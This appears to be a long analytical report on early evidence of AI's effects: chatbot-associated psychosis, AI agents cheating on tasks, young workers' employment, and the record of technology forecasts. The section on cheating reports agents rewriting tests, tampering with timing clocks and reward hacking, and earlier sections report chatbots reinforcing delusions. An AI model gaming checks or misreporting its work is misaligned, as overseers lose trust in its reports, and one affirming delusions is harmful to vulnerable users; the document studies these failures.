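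Suppose one person in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year. Among 500 million users, that would be 100,000 people a year, or more than 8,000 a month, even if ChatGPT were harmless. Many of them would probably discuss their strange new ideas with it. Reporters could then find many true accounts of psychosis involving chatbots without ChatGPT having caused any of them. But a real increase of several hundred cases a month could also go unnoticed among the rest.

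Three later studies provide a denominator, though each counts something different.

| Study | What it counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | One week | 0.07% |
| Aarhus University | Danish psychiatric patients whose notes suggested any harm from a chatbot | September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.07% (38 of 53,974) |
| Bergson and colleagues | American mental health patients whose notes linked a chatbot to worsening psychosis | December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) |

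OpenAI's October 2025 estimate amounts to about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. It includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it shows how many vulnerable people use the product, not how many it harms.

For the Danish study, Østergaard's group searched patients' notes for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. Delusions were the most common harm, affecting 11 patients. In 32 cases, patients seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The Danish share equals OpenAI's by coincidence. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so most cases would never have entered the records. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard calling the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", while acknowledging that greater awareness among staff probably caused part of the rise over time.

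The American study began after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI and then searched the hospital's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) selected patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, read the notes and identified three groups: 28 people whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 who used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes.

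In the first group, 17 of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% and 18% in the other two. The researchers infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more about recent events when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so be more likely to record that a chatbot was involved.

Bergson and colleagues also observe that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers 57% of the months studied, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. GPT-4o may have contributed to the excess, but so may ChatGPT's gain of hundreds of millions of users and news coverage that alerted doctors to the problem. The researchers say their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI's is about five times as high, and the two measure such different things that even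 closer agreement would mean little.

### Did the chatbot start the illness or colour it?

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recounts that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. More recent patients have believed that websites or satellites were controlling them. Sceptics can argue that a chatbot, like a satellite, supplies the subject of the delusion but does not cause the illness. According to a Slashdot account of Morrin's research, many researchers doubt AI could induce delusions in someone who was not already vulnerable. Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions".

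The Vanderbilt records partly support the sceptics. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. Most of the 28 patients had already received outpatient treatment or psychiatric medicine. Mania may also lead to chatbot use, rather than result from it, since someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and may turn to a chatbot because it is available at four in the morning.

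The main reply is that chatbots, unlike satellites, answer back. Someone who suspects that a television is sending them messages gets no confirmation from it, but a chatbot can agree, add details and discourage them from consulting anyone else. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The analysis covered only delusional users, so it is much stronger evidence that chatbots make delusions worse than that they create them.

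Vulnerability is also too common for the sceptics' point to be reassuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 to 120 million of 800 million users. A product that harmed only a small fraction of them would still be a public health problem, just as pollen is a problem even though it affects only people with allergies.

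The evidence so far suggests that chatbots can worsen delusions. The evidence that they can cause psychosis in a healthy person is much weaker, and the best of it comes from a few individuals, such as the Danish student. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and the seventh was psychosis-bench.

Østergaard has called for closely supervised experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with people. Researchers could also use OpenAI's updates as a natural experiment, by checking whether new cases rose after GG and HH appeared and fell after GPT-5 replaced them. A single hospital would see too few cases for this, since Vanderbilt recorded fewer than one a month. A national health service that routinely asked new patients about chatbots might record enough.

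### Cheating, which laboratories can find first

Delusions are hard to test for because the harm develops in a person over weeks. Cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, is much easier to study because all the evidence is on a computer. An agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests, and one told to make a program faster may tamper with the clock used to time it. A tester can set such a task, record every command and check whether the agent did the work or cheated.

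Researchers had seen this kind of failure long before agents had many users. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles without finishing the race, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players.

On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, METR, which had tested the model before its public release, reported that it had caught o3 trying to cheat in between 1% and 2% of its attempts at test tasks. By contrast, OpenAI completed the release of HH nine days later without having run any test for flattery.

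A laboratory can automatically run the 300 or so attempts needed to catch a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and repeat them for every new model, whereas following 300 people for months is a major study. Users are also badly placed to notice cheating, because the result looks the same as if the task had been done properly. A programmer whose agent reports that every test has passed has no reason to complain unless they read the code.

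Cheating rates in laboratory tests may still be a poor guide to ordinary work, because much of what people ask for lacks the score that an agent can exploit in a test task. Testers also count only the cheating they recognise, so they would record any well-hidden tampering as an honest success.

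## Workers' accounts and employment statistics

Laboratory tests can measure how often an AI agent cheats, but not whether employers are hiring fewer graduates. The best-dated evidence so far mostly goes against the idea that workers' accounts reveal such changes before statistics do. For young office workers and for freelancers, researchers used payroll or platform records to find a decline before the main surveys of workers took place. Workers might still notice losses early, since they see desks stay empty and clients stop calling before the losses are large enough to change national figures.

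### What Claude users expect

In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude then inferred respondents' occupations, career stages and worries from their answers. One fifth of respondents voiced concern about AI displacing workers, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). Early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to say that AI was replacing them or soon would, though Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the sample.

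Worry also rose with observed exposure, Anthropic's term for the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, the share of people who saw their own role as threatened was 1.3 points higher. The expected difference between an occupation with 20% exposure and one with 70% is only 6.5 points.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey and later linked about 9,700 people's responses to their use of Claude. Of these people, 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. Only 38% of that group, or about 4% of all respondents, gave AI as the reason. Respondents were much more pessimistic about junior colleagues, with over a third putting a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%.

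The people who delegated most to Claude were the most likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. This may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more. Anthropic found much the same pattern after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm.

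In the interviews, by contrast, people who described the largest speed-ups were more worried than those who described modest ones. The two findings are compatible, because someone can enjoy working faster and still wonder how long an employer will need them. But they make it hard to treat either enthusiasm or heavy use as a sign that someone's job is safe.

Both samples consist of people who use Claude and chose to answer. The interviews covered only personal accounts, so they left out anyone who used Claude solely through an employer. The survey excluded infrequent users and included few women and many programmers. Managers made up 23% of its respondents, compared with 7% of American jobs. They may know about hiring plans that others do not, but they are a poor source on what it is like to look for a first job.

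### Translators, illustrators and freelancers

Freelancers could feel an effect sooner than employees, because a client can stop commissioning work without dismissing anyone. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' association, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors. Nearly 800 responded, and 36% of the translators and 26% of the illustrators among them said they had already lost work to generative AI (European Writers' Council, *SoA Survey UK*, 2024). People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

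Researchers had already found a similar effect in the records of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes how they compared freelancers in services exposed to AI, such as proofreading, with those in services that early AI models could barely do. Within six to eight months of ChatGPT's release, the exposed group had about 2% fewer new contracts a month and 5% lower earnings. Designers had similar losses after image generators appeared in 2022. WashU Olin (2023), a business school in St. Louis, announced the findings in August 2023, five months before the Society of Authors survey.

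The survey's 36% is the share of responding translators who had lost work, while the 2% fall in Upwork contracts measures how much work disappeared. A small fall in the total can affect many people. If 36% of freelancers each lost one contract in 18 and the rest lost none, the total would fall by 2%.

Translators' difficulties began long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that wider use of Google Translate after 2010 was associated with lower translator employment. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' pay began to fall relative to average pay at around the same time. A translator who blamed generative AI in 2024 could have been describing the latest stage of a decline that began years earlier.

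Job-posting figures can also mislead, because they don't record when a freelancer loses a client. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) reported that translation apps had not reduced the number of job postings for language professionals, but translators could have been losing a good deal of work while that number held steady.

Freelancers' losses were a poor guide to which workers AI would harm next. On Upwork, the most experienced and best-rated freelancers lost the most, perhaps because AI helped weaker competitors produce similar work. Anyone who generalised from them in 2023 would have expected senior employees to be in trouble, but the payroll data later showed that junior employees fared worse.

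### The American payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by an exposure score, which estimates how much of a job a language model could speed up. Their main score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who first circulated it in March 2023:

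exposure = share of tasks a model could do alone in half the time + ½ × share that would also need extra software

A job with ten tasks, of which four fall in the first category and four in the second, scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. To have kept pace, young people's employment in the exposed jobs would have had to reach 110% of its starting level, and it stood at 89%. The shortfall is

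1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The headline figure in the first version of the study, published that August, was 13%, but it came from a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Comparing 13% with 19% therefore overstates how much the gap has grown.

Older workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable shortfall, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Pay hardly diverged either, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers were not leaving those jobs any faster than other jobs.

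Surveys of workers are badly suited to detecting a fall in junior hiring. Graduates who are never hired haven't lost a job, and they have no colleagues to notice their absence. Established staff might notice that no juniors have joined this year, but only if they remember how many usually do.

The drop in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. It did not appear where people mostly worked through tasks with Claude. Heavy delegators' optimism could still be justified, although it seems at odds with this finding. A senior developer who gives Claude the work a trainee used to do has reason to feel secure, even if the change hurts the trainee. That would also fit the survey respondents' greater fear for their junior colleagues.

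### Rival explanations

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so something besides AI could have reduced hiring in them. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for several of these differences. The data come from firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in June 2026 |
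|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, so adjusting for rates makes almost no difference. This check isn't conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and doesn't separate young workers from older ones.

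Another explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022. Over-hiring does not easily explain the other 17 points, and the results change little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computing jobs.

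Remote work is a more contested explanation. The economist Peter John Lambert and a co-author studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in the payroll data.

Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the range of uncertainty runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage. If graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But language models are especially good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so AI might directly reduce demand for graduates. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

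The timing raises a further doubt. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, accounts for changes at each firm and finds that the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. Other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate was consistent with no gap. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Both figures are open to question because ADP's sample contains too many large firms and the Census Bureau changed how it weighted the 2024 survey. The decline in young people's hiring looks real in office work, but the 19% figure describes ADP's clients and can't be generalized to the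 whole country.

### Little change in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared people who used AI with people in the same occupation who did not, which the payroll study could not do. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbot users already earned more than non-users before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, the two groups' earnings and hours moved together so closely that Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

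Early-career employment had also fallen in several of these occupations in Denmark, but no more at the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at the rest. Even if the fall at each workplace that encouraged it had been the largest compatible with the data, a third of a percentage point, that would explain less than a quarter (0.14 points) of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs.

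The comparison would miss a firm that did not yet encourage staff to use chatbots but had stopped hiring because its managers expected AI to do the work later. The records also end in December 2024, before coding agents were widely available and only a year after the adjusted American figures began to fall. The Danish results are strong evidence against large early effects on pay and hours, but they provide little information about 2026.

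In line with the pay records, 97.7% of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 19% of workers reported saving over an hour a day. Some of these workers probably misjudged their time savings, as the developers in METR's study did. Most users said they spent whatever time they saved on other tasks.

Workers also reported changes that do not appear in registers of pay and hours. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. These new duties have so far not changed what people earn. If they eventually do, the 2024 survey results will have been an early sign.

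### What scores and benchmarks had indicated

Exposure scores identified the affected occupations before workers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, one of them from 2018. With each score, young people's employment had fallen by 10% to 13% since ChatGPT's release in the most exposed fifth of occupations and had grown in the least exposed. A ranking made four years before ChatGPT therefore identified much the same occupations, although ranking them by how much office work they involve might have worked nearly as well.

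The scores did not indicate what would happen in those jobs. A 23-year-old accountant and a 53-year-old one have the same score, but only young workers fell behind. A high score is also compatible with more hiring, if cheaper work attracts enough new customers. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. All 11 Danish occupations scored highly, yet their combined share of the country's working hours held steady at about 20%. A forecast of job losses there based on the scores would have been wrong, at least up to the end of 2024.

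Benchmarks were even less direct evidence about employment. The best AI score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, which was a good reason to watch programmers' jobs. In 2025, AI matched or beat experienced people nearly half the time on a benchmark of tasks from a range of professions. Neither result could show whether employers would respond by hiring fewer trainees.

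Measures of actual use relate a little more directly to the labour market. Anthropic found that AI could take on at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in early 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). But the Danish workers show that people can use AI a lot without any change in their pay.

### The order of events

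| Date | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Exposure score | Researchers rank occupations by their suitability for machine learning |
| August 2023 | Records | The Upwork study reports fewer contracts and lower earnings |
| January 2024 | Workers | Translators and illustrators report losing work |
| April 2025 | Records | The first version of the Danish study reports minimal effects |
| May 2025 | News | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs |
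| August 2025 | Records | The first version of the payroll study reports a decline among young workers |
| December 2025 | Workers | Early-career Claude users express the most worry |
| April 2026 | Workers | Anthropic publishes the interview results and launches its survey |
| August 2026 | Records | The revised payroll study puts the shortfall at 19% |

For young workers, the interviews came four months after the payroll study and were published eight months after it. Fortune (2025) had already reported the payroll finding in September. Some young people must have noticed before August 2025 that jobs were scarce, but scattered complaints about a bad job market would not have shown that AI was the cause.

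For freelancers, workers' accounts came later than the statistics, as the Society of Authors survey came five months after the Upwork study. The survey did come 19 months before the payroll study, but this compares book translators with junior office staff, so it doesn't show that workers' accounts give earlier warning than statistics. The early warning came from looking at freelancers, and it appeared in their payment records as well as their opinions. The 2025 interviews in which Chinese painters said their pay or work had declined also came after the Upwork study.

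### How publicity affects what workers report

Publicity can raise the number of people who blame AI for lost work even if AI's effect on their work hasn't changed. Suppose 30 of every 100 translators lose a client each year for various reasons. If 3 of them blame AI before a wave of news stories and 12 do afterwards, the share who report losing work to AI quadruples even though the market is the same.

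Workers' explanations for lost income are less reliable the more often they have to guess at the cause. In a survey reported in The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, a third of the translators whose turnover fell in 2024 blamed AI. Another 20% said AI had nothing to do with it, citing causes such as the loss of a major client. Translators seldom learn why a client stopped calling, so even an honest answer may be wrong.

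PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey of about 600 British photographers covering the previous year. Although 58% said they had lost work to AI, the respondents' income had risen by 10%. They may have replaced the lost jobs with better-paid ones, or blamed AI for work they had lost for other reasons. Photographers who had left the profession were also unlikely to be in the sample.

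Publishers Weekly covered a later report by British creative organisations that gave the same four percentages for translators and illustrators as the January 2024 survey. A reader who saw both might mistake the repeated figures for confirmation from a second group of workers.

Anthropic's interviews were especially open to this influence. The participants used Anthropic's product and were interviewed by its AI, and its chief executive had publicly predicted huge job losses. Participants were more worried if people in their occupation used Claude more, which suggests that they knew something about their own work. But news stories about AI and jobs often concern programmers, who are also among Claude's heaviest users, so worry based only on the news could have produced the same pattern.

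People's answers about their own recent experience seem less influenced by news coverage. Danish workers heard plenty about AI in 2024, yet almost all said it had not changed their pay, and the records confirmed this. News coverage has more scope to influence opinions about other people's prospects, which were the gloomiest answers in Anthropic's survey.

Workers' accounts are more useful when they include details that the headlines would not have supplied than when they express general alarm. One software engineer told Anthropic's interviewer that they constantly worried about losing their job, "like anyone who has a white collar job these days". A software developer complained instead that project managers began assigning harder and harder bugs once AI arrived. Payroll records would not show that change, but researchers could check the claim against the company's own list of bugs.

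## The record of past forecasts

Workers can describe only what has already happened to them. Their accounts would be more valuable if people could use them to predict what will happen to others. Forecasts about earlier technologies give some idea of how often such predictions are right.

### From the telephone to the year 2000

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions about the telephone from between 1876 and the Second World War and compared them with what happened. According to Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet*, Pool concluded in 1983 that the best forecasters considered the technology and its market together. Alexander Graham Bell was one of the few who did. In 1878 he described to investors a network of wires linking homes, shops and factories. He had hardly any telephone users to watch, so he reasoned by analogy with gas and water pipes.

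Telephone companies were slow to learn from their users. In *America Calling* (1992), the sociologist Claude Fischer describes a manager in Seattle who listened to a sample of household calls in 1909, classed 30% of them as idle gossip, and wanted fewer such calls. The industry did little to promote the telephone for friendly conversation until the 1920s. The manager had accurately observed one of the telephone's most important uses but mistook it for misuse.

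Book and Frontani repeated Pool's exercise with 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, mostly from newspapers and magazines. Their main result is a list of themes, such as the transformation of schools and the loss of privacy, not a success rate. They also cite a test in which high-school seniors were as good as industry experts at guessing which new technologies would succeed.

A 1982 study by the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, predicted that teletext and videotex, which sent pages of text to television sets or special terminals, would be fairly widespread in American homes by 1998. According to Pew Research Center, neither caught on, because they were slow and lacked common standards, but about a quarter of Americans were online by then. The study was wrong about the technology but correctly predicted many of the consequences, including more work from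 home, personalised news, online banking, and a stream of information flowing out of the home about the people in it. Other possibilities it described were regular electronic referendums, an end to the two-party system and a computer that ordered paper towels every week.

Most of the successful predictions follow from the idea that sending information into and out of the home would become cheap. The failed predictions also required election officials, parties or shoppers to change how they made decisions. The passages that Pew quotes are imagined scenes from 1998, not accounts of households that had already tried the services. Watching a few hundred early subscribers might have shown whether people wanted a computer to choose their groceries, but it could hardly have shown that a different network would replace videotex.

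The best-known list of forecasts to have been scored comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and counted it as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this standard. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and less than about half in each of the other eight fields.

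Kahn and Wiener did not need to watch users to make good predictions about computing. Albright's explanation is that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. No such trend supported the prediction of human hibernation, which was among the worst rated.

The 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, partly because one of the four best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers", would have been correct whether computers created clerical jobs or abolished them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same list, so it is hard to tell the bold forecasts from the obvious ones. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. If they meant that they expected that many to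 come true, their accuracy was about half what they expected.

### Predicting effects

Forecasts of how a technology will affect people are the most relevant here, and they seem to be the hardest to get right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined predictions made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all.

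The forecasting method seems to matter more for predicting dates. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Mullins describes earlier analyses for the US Department of Defense in which forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative information and less accurate if they were made more than ten years ahead.

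These results leave room for forecasts based on observing users. A trend line can help predict when a chatbot will become cheap enough for everyone, but it is little help in predicting whether its users will grow lonelier. Three well-known cases give mixed evidence on whether observers can predict such effects.

### An ethnographer at Nokia

In 2009 the ethnographer Tricia Wang did research in China for Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones. By her account, she sold dumplings on the street to construction workers and spent days and nights in internet cafés with young people. She concluded that even people on low incomes would make large sacrifices to own a smartphone, and advised the company to develop affordable ones for them. Nokia's staff replied that her sample of about 100 people was tiny compared with their own millions of data points, which showed no such demand.

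Demand for smartphones in China then grew rapidly, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Wang told the story that year in an essay, *Why Big Data Needs Thick Data*, and again in a popular 2016 TED talk.

The stronger objection to Wang's sample is that it was not random, rather than that it was small. People who spend their nights in internet cafés probably want the internet on their phones more than most people do. A random sample of 100 would have been enough to distinguish a country where most people want a smartphone from one where hardly anyone does, since it can estimate a share to within about 10 percentage points. Nokia's surveys had a different weakness. They asked about the products and habits people already had, and many respondents had never used a smartphone.

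The case is seriously limited as evidence for fieldwork because it rests largely on Wang's own account, which she published after Nokia had failed. Readers cannot check how specific her forecast was in 2009, how probable she thought it was, or whether she made other predictions that turned out wrong. Mistaken warnings that companies were right to ignore are also less likely to be written about than correct ones.

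It is also doubtful that Nokia declined because it ignored Wang. In 2009, the company already sold more smartphones than any competitor. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, interviewed 76 people, mostly Nokia managers and engineers, and attributed much of the decline to fear inside the company. Middle managers were afraid to tell their superiors how far behind Nokia's software was. If they are right, Nokia would probably have struggled even after accepting Wang's forecast, because knowing that Chinese workers wanted a smartphone would not have helped its engineers build a better one.

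### Loneliness on the early internet

The HomeNet study's researchers gave a public warning that mostly did not hold up. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited families in Pittsburgh and gave them computers and internet access. They logged how much each person went online and used questionnaires to measure loneliness, depression and social contact before people started and again a year or two later.

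*Internet Paradox* (1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households. Heavier internet users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink slightly, and became somewhat lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people mainly used the internet to communicate. The effects were small, but the study made the front page of the *New York Times*.

The study had no comparison group of families without the internet. In a published comment, Shapiro (1999) pointed out that many of the participants were teenagers near the end of high school or parents who sat on the boards of community groups, so their social circles might have shrunk anyway. Shrinking circles alone would not explain why heavier users fared worse than lighter ones, but people losing contact with their friends might also have gone online more.

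Kraut and colleagues (2002) returned to 208 of the original participants for *Internet Paradox Revisited* and found that the harmful effects had largely disappeared after three years. In 1998 and 1999, they also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television. Those who used the internet more generally had more social contact and better well-being.

There are at least three possible explanations for the change in results. People may have learned to use the internet in ways that suited them, or the internet may have become more sociable as their friends and relatives joined. The first result may also have been partly a statistical accident. The implications for chatbots differ, because the original warning correctly described a passing stage only under the first two explanations. For a regulator who had to act in 1998, though, the warning was a false alarm in that the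 effect did not last, and the correction took four years to appear.

A more worrying finding from the second group is that outgoing people and those with plenty of social support did better the more they used the internet, while people with less support tended to do worse. The average concealed this difference. By contrast, among the daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, people with little support reported the largest gains. The HomeNet team had measured well-being more than once, whereas Beacock's team had asked people how they felt about the change, which is a reason to repeat the HomeNet design with chatbot users before accepting the more cheerful result.

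### How Google's flu estimates drifted

Google Flu Trends was an attempt to get early warning of illness from search logs. American health authorities published the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), tested 50 million common searches to find those that rose and fell with the official figures, and kept 45. Their model was simple:

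logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

Here *P* is the share of visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that belong to the chosen group, and logit(*x*) means ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The model's estimates came out before the official figures. In a flu season that was not used to build the model, the two had an average correlation of 0.97, which looked excellent.

The model depends on sick people continuing to search in the same way. When shares are small and β₁ is 1, its estimate is almost proportional to *Q*. Suppose flu accounts for 2% of visits, and frightening news then makes people search for flu 50% more often. The model's estimate will rise to about 3%, even though nobody else has fallen ill.

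Google's flu estimates first failed in spring 2009, when swine flu arrived outside the usual season and the estimates were too low. The company revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, the estimates were about twice the official figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that they had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks since August 2011.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible. For example, when someone searched for a cough, the site might suggest searches about flu, which the model would count as signs of illness. The researchers also compared three ways of estimating the current level of flu.

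| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Official figures from earlier weeks alone | 0.311 |
| Both together | 0.232 |

Simply projecting forward from the old official figures would have been more accurate than Google's estimates. Adding the search data to those figures cut the error by a quarter, so the data was still useful to someone who kept correcting it. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

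Chatbot logs have the same weakness, and it may be worse because developers so often change both the model and the product around it. A rise in emotional conversations could mean that people are lonelier, or that a new version's replies include more personal questions. The flu team could detect the drift by checking against official figures that arrived two weeks later, but there are no such figures for emotional dependence on chatbots.

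### What forecasters expected of AI

In summer and autumn 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress.

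| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Their forecasts for some other technologies were too optimistic. Both overestimated how quickly green hydrogen would become cheaper, and the superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

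Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily outperformed educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have failed badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

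Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

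So forecasters can predict benchmark scores tolerably well a year ahead, and people who watch users would have to offer either better forecasts or something different, probably forecasts about other subjects. The tournament's resolved questions covered subjects such as benchmarks, weapons and energy, so they provide very little evidence about who can foresee AI's effects on work or relationships. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views about longer-term dangers.

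### A panel that asks about use

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that includes questions about AI use. The respondents are 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their reasoning in writing.

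In one of those surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Later estimates come from a national survey of AI use at work by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the survey's estimate for the second quarter of 2026, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports the one for August.

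| | Share of US working hours |
|---|---|
| Starting figure shown to the panel | 2% |
| Revised estimate for late 2024 | 4.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |
| August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Median expert forecast for 2030 | 18% |

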